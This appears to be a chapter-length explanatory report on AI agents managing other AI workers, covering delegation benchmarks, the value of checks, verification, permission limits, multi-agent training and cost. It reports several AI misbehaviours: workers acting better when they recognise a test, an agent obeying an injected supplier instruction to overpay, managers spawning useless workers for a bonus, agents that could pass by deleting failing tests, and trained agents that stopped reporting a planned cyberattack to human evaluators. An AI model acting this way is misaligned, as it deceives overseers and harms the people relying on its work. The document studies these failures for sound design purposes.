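A manager could skip much of this learning if someone gave it a written profile of each worker. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from seven companies on three sets of tasks, for a total of 23,375 task attempts. The researchers first ran each model on a fifth of the tasks to measure its strengths. On the rest, each model took a turn as manager and could delegate parts of the work to the others.

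Profiles made almost no difference to how well the managers completed their tasks, but they did affect which workers the managers chose. The table shows how often managers delegated to the worker with the best measured record for the skill involved.

| What the manager had | Delegations | Went to the best worker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the workers' names | 339 | 14.2% |
| Profiles from companies' claims and public rankings, in its instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
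| Profiles with measured success rates, in its instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Profiles written by two AI judges, in its instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Profiles with measured success rates, to open when needed | 122 | 29.5% |

Managers that had to open the profiles themselves chose best, perhaps because they read them with a particular subtask in mind. But with only 122 delegations, the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. The test also ranks workers by the same success rates that the measured profiles contain, so it shows how well managers followed the profiles but not whether the profiles were right.

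Some of the profiles were based on little evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's profile listed "domain-policy compliance" as a strength because the model had succeeded in 9 of 11 cases, which put it second of ten models. One more failure among those 11 would have lowered its rate from 82% to 73%. A profile should therefore include the number of cases, as these did, and the manager should give small samples less weight.

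The managers rarely delegated, which is probably why better choices didn't improve the results. Managers that knew only the workers' names delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA and 0.02 times per task on a set of customer-service tasks. Gao and colleagues estimate that giving every task to the best worker for its main skill could raise the success rate by 15 to 31 percentage points. This is an optimistic upper limit because it assumes that workers do as well on new tasks as they did on old ones.

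Some managers also preferred workers made by their own company. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though this figure comes from only 52 delegations. Claude models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance. A developer could hide the workers' model names from the manager and show only their records.

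### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the manager does. Suppose a worker's output has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $100, and having another worker redo the job would cost $20. The expected loss from accepting the output is $10, less than the cost of redoing the job, so the manager should accept it. Redoing the job makes sense only if the chance of an error is above 20%, so a check is worth paying for only if it could raise the manager's estimate above that level.

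A check might be equally likely to come back good or bad, with a good result lowering the chance of an error to 5% and a bad one raising it to 15%. The manager would learn something from this check but accept the work either way, so the check is worth nothing. A more informative check might come back bad only a tenth of the time but raise the chance of an error to 55% when it did. The manager would then redo the job after a bad result, cutting its expected loss from $10 to $6.50, so this check is worth up to $3.50.

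*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models make such decisions well. It uses 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. Each scenario states all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. The table shows how often each of seven models made all three decisions correctly, and its results on two smaller sets of first decisions.

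| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless checks, of 32 | Useful checks skipped, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Six of the models bought needless checks far more often than they skipped useful ones. Of their 108 needless checks, 61 could not have lowered later costs at all. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, but the test would lower its later losses by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

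The models also overreacted in a scenario where the best policy was to keep a partner on an ordinary contract after a success and move it to a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. They responded to the evidence but chose too much protection in both cases.

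Giving the models the exact probabilities helped only slightly. In 24 scenarios, the researchers calculated what a perfect reasoner would believe about the partner and added it to the prompt. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new mistakes. These models seem to have trouble both estimating probabilities and deciding what to do with them. This supports Papamarkou and colleagues' case for a separate controller. A few lines of ordinary software can compare the value of a check with its price, so the manager only has to supply the numbers.

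Real managers face a harder problem, because nobody tells them the probabilities or how bad a mistake would be. The benchmark also ran each scenario only once per model, and some of the errors by DeepSeek and Qwen were answers that the software couldn't read. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that a language model can do this reasoning almost perfectly when it has the numbers. The same model had the 92% hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' test, so judging other workers well is evidently a different skill from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge.

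### Four scouts, one of whom lies

In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the model starts with the information that its partners are imperfect. Anthropic tested whether Claude models would detect an unreliable source without being warned. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions.

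The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, listeners running on Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, but those running on the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the result of a listener that knew who was lying.

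A manager can create the same kind of overlap by giving two workers a few of the same servers to examine. If one worker is wrong about 10% of its servers and the other is always right, an overlap of four servers has a 34% chance of exposing at least one error, and an overlap of ten has a 65% chance. When the workers disagree, the manager knows that one of them is wrong but not which one, so it has to check the server itself or ask a third worker.

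The manager needs a separate estimate of each worker's reliability, so that it can doubt a worker with a bad record and still listen to a reliable one that disagrees with the rest. Anthropic points out that a general increase in suspicion would fix excessive trust but make the manager more likely to dismiss information that only one worker has. Groups in the hidden-profile experiment failed partly because they gave too little weight to a fact that only one member had.

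### Why a worker's record can mislead

Most records are too short to tell similar workers apart. The manager would need about 200 results from each worker to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, at the usual standard of statistical significance. If it kept separate records for three kinds of task, it would need 600 from each worker. A short record is probably most useful for detecting a very bad worker, which takes far fewer results. To compare similar workers, the manager can test them on old jobs whose correct answers it already knows.

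Joint results also make it hard to tell who made a mistake. Suppose a job succeeds only if two workers both do their part, and each is independently right 80% of the time. If the job fails, there is a 56% chance that any given one of them made a mistake. A manager who counts the failure against both will be unfair to one of them most of the time. The manager can avoid this by using a separate acceptance check for each part.

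Sometimes it is worth paying a little more for a clearer result. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model made three decisions. For the first, it could follow one adviser's route at an expected cost of 1.860 or reserve both advisers' routes at 1.837. Reserving both revealed only whether at least one route had worked. Following a single adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost of all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reserved both routes. In seven matched cases where the same information came from an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time. It apparently failed to account for the same information when it came from ordinary work.

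Even a long record can become outdated when a company updates its model. In Artificial Analysis' test, for example, GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A manager that relied only on the old record would distrust the new model far too much. It should still keep that record, since a new version may share many of its predecessor's habits.

Another of Chu and Huang's scenarios shows how to allow for such a change. A partner is either good at a kind of job, with a 90% success rate, or weak at it, with 30%. The chance that it is good starts at 70% and rises to 87.5% after one success. A software update then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability, in which case it is equally likely to be good or weak. The chance that it is good is now

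0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

This gives the next job a 73.5% chance of success. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the 3.50 cost of a guaranteed backup. If the first job had failed, the expected loss would be 5.88 and the backup would be better. The old result still affects the decision, though the update has made it weaker evidence.

A manager that doesn't know when updates happen can give recent jobs more weight than old ones. For example, a worker might succeed at 45 of 50 jobs and then fail four of the next five. If the manager counts every job equally, its estimate of the worker's reliability is still 0.82. If each of the first 50 jobs counts a tenth as much as a recent one, the estimate falls to 0.54, low enough for the manager to investigate. Qiao suggests a similar forgetting factor because old results slowed the system down when a simulated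 worker's ability kept rising and falling.

Finally, a worker may behave differently when someone is checking. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), cited by Chu and Huang, found that people often made less effort when their principal controlled them. An AI worker is more likely to cause the opposite problem, because it may work more carefully than usual if it recognises a test from clues such as an invented company name. A worker that gets 95% of obvious tests right but only 80% of its ordinary jobs will look much better in the record than it is.

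The manager can largely avoid this by waiting until the reports arrive and then choosing at random which jobs to audit. By then the worker can't change how it did the job. For example, the manager could pick five of the 40 servers and compare the worker's measurements with the cloud provider's records. The directive would be the same as on any other day, so the worker couldn't tell from it which five the manager would check.

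## Checks, limits on authority and incentives

The manager can audit five of the 40 servers to learn how far to trust the worker next time. But this won't catch a mistake on one of the other 35, and by the time of the audit the contracts worker may already have priced a discount on the wrong number of servers. The manager, or whoever designs the system, can also check work before anything else depends on it and limit what each worker can do. Developers can also train models to work in a team.

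### Checking before the next step

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work. They turned 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects into chains of 20 requests each. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. A separate program then ran hidden tests written by the projects' developers, and the agent never saw the results.

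Ten models completed about 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Part of the drop is due to compounding. If each request has a 3% to 6% chance of failing, the chance of completing all 20 in a chain is between 54% and 29%. But mistakes also caused further mistakes, and a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it hardly mattered whether an agent or a person had written it.

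The agents wrote their own tests and declared a request finished when those passed, but this barely reduced the number of undetected mistakes. A useful test has to come from a source other than the worker, and the worker must not be able to change it. The benchmark's tests ran in a separate container that read only the submitted code, so an agent couldn't pass by deleting a failing test. For the servers worker, an equivalent test would use page-loading times from a monitoring service that it has no permission to change.

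After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta then sent the agent one message saying that verification had failed and allowed it one repair attempt. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. A fresh start on the same code without the message didn't help. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain and sometimes broke things that had worked.

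Telling an agent what failed works better than repeatedly rejecting its work without explanation. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that their work had been rejected, they had repaired 30% of their mistakes after one round and 54% to 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three unexplained rejections. Wrongly rejecting one correct request in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting every second one removed most of the benefit of sending work back. A manager can therefore send work back on a reasonable suspicion, preferably with a supporting fact such as "the customer's night report timed out at 2 a.m."

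Few managers will have tests this good. They existed only because human developers had already made the same changes and written tests for them.

### A second model as the check

When there is no test, the manager can ask another agent to review the work. Cuadron and Gupta tried this with the same ten models. Each model judged 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

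Such a strict reviewer would be close to useless to a manager. Suppose 5% of the work is wrong, and the reviewer rejects 65% of the wrong work and 50% of the correct work. Only about 6% of its rejections would be justified, and none of the models was much better at telling wrong work from correct work. A reviewer should do somewhat better in ordinary use, because it normally sees some obvious errors too, whereas the wrong code in this experiment had already got past the model that wrote it.

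A common objection to AI review is that a reviewer built on the same model as the worker will repeat the worker's errors. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), which describes an agent system for climate science, asserts that two reviewers running on the same model have no independence. The system therefore uses two reviewers from different model families. It also instructs them to trust the code's output over descriptions of the data.

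Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the objection on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30 pieces. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52.2% of the errors found were found by both, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them. The objection is therefore partly right, but *CMIP-Forge* overstates it, because a second copy of the same model still finds some errors that the first missed.

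GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer. The mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, scored no higher than the original model did when reviewing its own work. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A manager should probably choose a reviewer for its ability first, and only then for being a different model.

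Reviewing in a new session seems to matter less than Song first thought. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued that a model judges its work better without the conversation that produced it. When the later paper excludes one run of uncertain origin, the advantage over a single review in the same session shrinks to 1.5 points, which could be chance. A second review in the same session looks worse, since another of Song's studies found that it raised false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

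### Splitting work until someone can check it

These results favour work that has an objective test, and Tomašev and colleagues build their framework for delegation around that idea. In their "contract-first decomposition", a manager delegates a task only if it can verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the manager keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified with the checks available. Before work starts, the manager and worker also agree on the worker's role, its limits and how often it will report.

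The instruction "Cut server costs without affecting customers" is hard to verify as a single task. The manager could split it into three parts: measure the load on all 40 servers, shrink or switch off the idle ones, and compare page speeds before and after. It could then check the first two against the cloud provider's records and the third against the monitoring service's data.

Every part of a split task can pass its check while the whole fails, as when the contracts worker counted a discount on servers that no longer existed. The manager therefore also needs to check the combined result, in this case the bill. Further splitting also adds handoffs, each of which can lose information. Some goals, such as an appealing logo, cannot be turned into a test. For those, Tomašev and colleagues rely instead on human feedback, trusted workers or expensive supervision.

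The framework also distinguishes monitoring the outcome from monitoring the process. Monitoring the process takes more resources but suits long or critical jobs. A manager can ask the worker for progress reports, or watch the effects of the work in a shared file or database, which doesn't depend on the worker's honesty. In the coding experiment, once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than it would have on correct code. Similarly, checking after the first five servers could let the manager correct a misreading before the worker repeats it on the other 35.

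### Reputation, trust and responsibility

Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for the public, verifiable history of an agent's work and "trust" for the delegating agent's private judgement. The level of trust required depends on the task. A worker that succeeds in 95% of its jobs may be good enough to draft a report but not to delete a database.

A worker then gains authority as it builds a good record. One with a poor or short history gets a low spending cap and compulsory supervision, while one with a strong history works with little interference. If a worker's reputation suddenly drops, the system automatically withdraws its permissions. A worker could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs, so the record has to include how difficult each job was.

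If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, B has to verify C's work. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. B can't excuse a failure by blaming C. For long chains, the framework proposes "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. A company would have to back an agent's acceptance of responsibility. The duty to check is useful even without legal liability, because the manager can't simply pass on a worker's claim that it "saved $8,000 with no effect on customers" without verifying it.

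These are proposals, and the paper reports no experiments. The results above show that an outside check helps in a chain of coding tasks, and Qiao's experiments support choosing workers by their records. Neither tests contract-first decomposition, authority that grows with a worker's record, or firebreaks. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the overhead would outweigh the benefit for short, simple and low-stakes tasks.

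### Granting no more than one holds

Restricting what workers may do can limit the damage from mistakes their manager fails to catch. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that each level of a chain receive no more authority than the level above it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, that an agent pass on only the part of its authority that the subtask needs, down to specific operations on specific data. Even if the manager may change any of the company's systems, the servers worker should get permission only to shrink or switch off the 40 listed servers and to read their usage records.

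A manager also has to divide its spending limit among its workers. If a manager with a $10,000 limit gave each of three workers the same limit, no worker would have more authority than the manager, but together they could spend $30,000. Permission to read a file doesn't have to be divided this way, and the manager can safely give it to all of them.

A limit on each action can also fail to limit the total loss. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a purchasing agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. It follows an instruction on one supplier's web page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. Every order is within its authority. If each were for the full 50,000 rupees, the company would overpay by about 333,000 rupees in total. A monthly cap, or a pause after several orders from one supplier, would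 have reduced the loss.

Limiting what a worker reads can even improve its work. Ruan and colleagues gave workers either no background, everything the manager had, or a selection of it. Their results by difficulty imply 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, respectively, a smaller gain than the averages in the paper suggest. But a manager can also give a worker too little. Guo and colleagues found that a worker may invent a result when it lacks a tool or file it needs.

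### How much to leave unreviewed

Even within its permissions, a worker takes some actions that a manager might want to approve first. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost of one action as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that the worker takes without review, c_r is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action. The term β measures how much that harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, because errors then build on one another. If β is above zero and h is less than c_r, the cost is lowest at

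a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

or at full autonomy if this comes to more than 1. If h is equal to or greater than c_r, the manager should review everything.

Suppose a review of one server change costs $3, the basic expected harm is $1 and β is 1.5. Then a* is 2/3, so the manager should review about 13 of the 40 changes. (The book gives 78% autonomy for harm at "a third" of the review cost, but that figure fits a ratio of 0.3.)

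| Policy for 40 changes | Expected cost if h is $1 | Expected cost if h is $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Review every change | $120 | $120 |
| Review a third of them | $93 | $200 |
| Review none | $100 | $300 |

When the harm, h, is $1, the best policy saves only $7 compared with no review. But if the manager assumes h is $1 and it is really $3, the same policy costs $80 more than reviewing everything. A manager that is unsure about h should therefore lean towards more review.

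Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these quantities for real agents, so the formula is more useful for reasoning than for setting an exact share. It also assumes that a review catches every error. If a reviewer catches only a fifth of them, and errors don't spread, a review is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than five times its cost. The lenient reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment caught 5% to 23% of errors.

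The formula also treats all actions alike, but the manager should use its 13 reviews for the changes that could do the most damage, such as the one to the tax department's server. The book recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of action, and no autonomy where the law requires a human decision.

Darapaneni and colleagues limit the total budget using a 2002 result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who found that spending on information security should not exceed about 37% of the expected loss. If the contracts worker has a 10% chance of losing the company $94,500, the limit is about $3,500. This limit can conflict with the first formula, under which a $3 review is worthwhile if it prevents $3.10 of harm. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar of protection achieves less than the last, while the first formula is based on the assumption that every review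 works perfectly.

### Training in place of wages

The reward in reinforcement learning is the closest thing an AI worker has to a wage. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the choices it made in high-scoring attempts more likely.

The simplest way to train a manager is by imitation, without a reward. Ruan and colleagues collected about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash managing jobs, then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate them. With Gemini 3 Flash still doing the workers' tasks, accuracy on the 165 GAIA questions rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, or about 19 more correct answers. The average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68 because the trained manager made 56% more attempts.

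In another test, Ruan and colleagues left the manager's model unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite its instructions over five rounds, using the results and costs of earlier runs. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a gain of only five questions, and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace hand-written rules about the number of workers and their roles, such as those in Anthropic's 2025 research system. Reinforcement learning can do this, but the developer first has to decide whose choices to reward. If the cloud bill falls by 15%, the reason might be the manager's plan or one good worker, and another worker might have done nothing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, notes that training has to divide credit among the agents as well as among the steps each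 one took.

One solution is to train only the manager. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2.5 left its workers unchanged because it was unclear which agent was responsible for a result, and because training the manager and workers together was unstable. The manager can then learn to use its workers better, but the workers don't improve.

### Workers that learn to contribute little

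When several agents share a reward, training can teach one of them to do almost nothing. Whenever the team succeeds, training reinforces everything its members did, including an idle worker's empty replies. AI agents in training usually each get the full reward, so the cause differs from that in a human team of nine, where each member might get a ninth of a bonus and decide that extra effort isn't worth it.

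Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another works it out. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or repeated the planner's text. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding its contribution and seeing how much the next step changed. The second agent's influence was substantial before training but much smaller afterwards.

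| Version of the system | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After ordinary training | 74.4% |
| After training, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| After training with the researchers' changes | 78.4% |

The drop from 75.0% to 74.4% is about three problems in 500 and could be chance, so the loss of influence is better evidence of the problem than the lower score.

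Zhang and colleagues trace part of the cause to the training formula, which divides each turn's effect by the number of turns in the attempt. If two attempts earn the same reward, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/6 in a six-turn attempt. Training therefore favours short successes, and attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short. Zhang and colleagues also say that short failed attempts receive a smaller penalty than long ones, but by the same arithmetic the penalty should be larger.

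Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem, so the researchers also rewarded steps that influenced what came next, and rewarded the second agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helped. They combined the reward for influence with the reward for the final answer, because a convincing mistake can also be very influential.

Rewards meant to encourage teamwork can also backfire. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes managers that start useless workers to earn a bonus for working in parallel. It also warns that when a model from the same family scores the work, the scorer and the worker can drift together until the score is a poor measure of quality. Using proof-checking software or tests that the worker can't alter avoids this problem.

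### Rewarding the whole team

Zarov and colleagues nevertheless got good results by giving every agent the same reward, based on the team's performance, without estimating individual contributions. They trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model, to act as both a manager and up to eight workers. A time limit made parallel work valuable, and a penalty discouraged the manager from using fewer workers than it was allowed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, though this average includes runs with only one agent.

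The amount of data may explain why such crude credit can work. Suppose one worker's effort raises the team's chance of success from 50% to 60%. In 16 attempts, half with the effort and half without, chance typically shifts the difference between the halves by about 25 points, enough to hide the 10-point benefit. In 3,200 attempts split the same way, chance typically shifts it by less than 2 points. Zarov and colleagues started with 200 groups of 16 attempts per training step, or 3,200 in all. But they didn't compare shared credit with individual credit, so individual credit might have worked better.

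The agents also learned to review each other's work. The share of team runs with such a review rose from 40% to 67%, and managers hired more workers just to verify results. Reviews were not directly rewarded, so they presumably became more common because they helped teams score higher. The share of runs in which a worker planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%.

The agents became less likely during training to report to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues placed them in invented situations, including one where other agents were planning a cyberattack to pass an evaluation. The trained agents kept refusing to take part, but the share of runs in which any of them told the human evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. In another scenario, engineers who refused to sign a false safety report became less likely to tell the regulator,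 though the reporting rate later recovered most of the way.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments don't establish the cause. They plan to reward reporting in future work. The reports a manager depends on could decline for the same reason, so developers should score the accuracy of those reports as well as the team's result.

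## Whether adding a manager improves results

Checks, permissions and training can improve a hierarchy, but they add to its cost. The company could instead give one agent the whole cloud bill, or let three equal agents divide it among themselves. A manager is worth adding only if it does better than these alternatives.

Ideally, a comparison between a managed team and a single agent gives both the same total computation, because most systems do better with more. Suppose one agent has a 40% chance of solving a problem. Four independent attempts, with no manager, would produce at least one correct answer 87% of the time. A team that uses four times as many tokens should therefore have to beat four attempts by a single agent. The 87% is optimistic, since someone has to recognise the correct answer and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

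### More agents or more computation

In 2025, Anthropic found that a Claude Opus 4 manager with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. If the single agent had scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically used almost four times as many tokens as its single agents, so the team probably used more computation in this test.

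In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. A manager can still be a good way to use those tokens, because a single agent can read only as much as its context window holds. That limit was 200,000 tokens in the 2025 system, so models with million-token windows should need a manager less often.

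*Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, relays newer results from Anthropic and its employee Lance Martin. On the full BrowseComp set, Claude Fable 5 working alone answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, at $40.56 per question. When it managed cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 workers, it answered 86.8% correctly, at $18.53 per question. On an easier subset, using workers raised the cost by 60% and didn't improve the results.

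The questions in the full set each required about 31 million tokens of reading, compared with 0.37 million in the easier one. A cheap worker saves money on every token it reads in the manager's place, but each handoff costs something, because one model has to write the text and another has to read it. If the worker reads N tokens, p_m and p_w are the two models' prices per token, and h is the cost of the handoff, delegation saves money when

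N × (p_m − p_w) > h

In Claude Fast's example, the directive and the report are each 2,000 tokens long. At Sonnet 5's standard price, the handoff costs about $0.16 and each million tokens the worker reads saves $7, so delegating saves money only if the worker reads more than about 22,000 tokens.

By this arithmetic, delegation should have saved money on the easier questions too, so some of the extra cost must come from elsewhere. Claude Fast points out that parallel workers often read the same material. Loading and storing a new worker's background also costs slightly more than the normal price, while an agent that continues working can reread stored text for a tenth of the normal price.

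### A strong manager with a weak worker

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested a similar division of labour on 200 programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. The manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, couldn't open any files. It sent workers running on the cheaper GPT-5-mini to investigate, wrote a plan from their reports, and reviewed their code. The token counts are Liu's estimates.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Strong-model tokens per problem | Weak-model tokens per problem |
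|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak workers | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Weak model, with the strong model only reviewing | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The managed team used more than twice as many tokens in total as the strong model alone, but less than a quarter as many strong-model tokens. It was cheaper as long as a weak-model token cost less than 39% as much as a strong-model token. The difference between 62% and 60% is only four problems, which could easily be due to chance.

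Liu also tried the weak model as the manager on 50 of the problems. That team solved 21, one fewer than the weak model did alone, and used about five times as many tokens. With the strong manager, the team solved 32 of the same 50. The two teams used similar totals, 75,000 and 67,000 tokens, so the extra tokens can't explain the strong manager's advantage. This comes closest of these studies to an equal comparison, but it compares two managers rather than having a manager with having none.

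The results on those 50 problems may make the hierarchy look better than it is, because Liu apparently used the same problems to choose how to instruct the workers. The team solved 26 when workers had to follow the plan exactly, 27 when they could always use their judgement, and 32 when they had freedom at first and then had to follow corrections strictly. The managed team solved ten more of these problems than the weak model alone, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 150, the gain was about 9 points, and the team solved 92 problems while the strong model solved 91.

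Research hasn't settled whether the manager or the workers need the better model. Liu cites research by Khattab and colleagues in which teams with a weak manager and strong workers did up to 31% better on some benchmarks than teams running on a single model.

When the manager intervenes also matters. In another of Martin's experiments that Claude Fast describes, Sonnet 5 guided by Fable 5 achieved about 90% of the improvement Fable 5 achieved alone, at about 34% of the token cost. Fable 5's initial ranking of ideas tended to be the reverse of what worked. Most of the benefit came later, when it redirected Sonnet 5 away from small gains. A manager that wrote a plan and then waited for the final reports would have missed most of that benefit.

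### Delegating too much and too little

A manager also has to recognise when it doesn't need workers. For MS-Eval, Ding and colleagues took 166 tasks in areas such as online retail and academic research, and judged in advance that 89 would benefit from delegation and 77 would not. Eight models then attempted every task, alone and with specialised workers available.

The table covers both kinds of mistake. The last two columns, calculated from the study's scores, compare each model with the same model working alone, on the tasks where it chose to delegate. The cost column includes only tasks the model solved.

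| Model | Failed to delegate when useful | Delegated needlessly | Success compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 times | 0.96 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 times | 1.60 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 times | 2.13 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 times | 1.47 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 times | 2.02 times |
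| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 times | 1.93 times |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 times | 1.66 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 times | 2.65 times |

The study measured the difference in cost rather than holding cost equal, but the result is still clear for three models, which spent more and solved fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, although it had made nearly perfect decisions in Chu and Huang's test, which supplied all the probabilities and costs. Kimi K3 spent less and solved more tasks, perhaps partly because the experiment ran on its own developer's agent program.

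Better decisions about delegation might not be enough to improve results. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own plan for each task, which specified when to delegate and to which kind of worker. It followed the plans almost perfectly and needed 13% fewer steps by the study's measure of efficiency, but it solved about as many tasks as it did alone, at 3.2 times the cost. The plans were designed for parallel work and short context windows, so the workers mainly made the work faster.

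In 1,328 matched pairs of runs, the system with workers did better 625 times and worse 703 times, where "worse" includes succeeding at a higher cost. In 305 of the better runs, the manager had done everything itself. Excluding the runs without delegation leaves 320 better and 449 worse. The excluded runs show how much chance or different instructions can change results, even when no worker does anything. Anthropic's advice in October 2026 to merge some workers back into the main agent fits these results well.

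### One lead and 999 helpers

The largest hierarchy with a published result is the team of 1,000 agents that Martin describes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that one lead and 999 helpers, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. This means they wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The developers made the lead responsible for dividing the problem and assigning the pieces. They told the helpers to expect assignments from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear. They gave no other guidance on organising the team, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time remained.

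A shared database could do much of a manager's usual work. The agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. A helper that can see which statements are unclaimed doesn't need to ask the lead for one. The proof assistant Lean checked the helpers' proofs, so the lead didn't have to judge whether they were correct.

The developers had also partly divided the problem in advance. They supplied 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, and 47 smaller results that agents had already proved in an earlier project.

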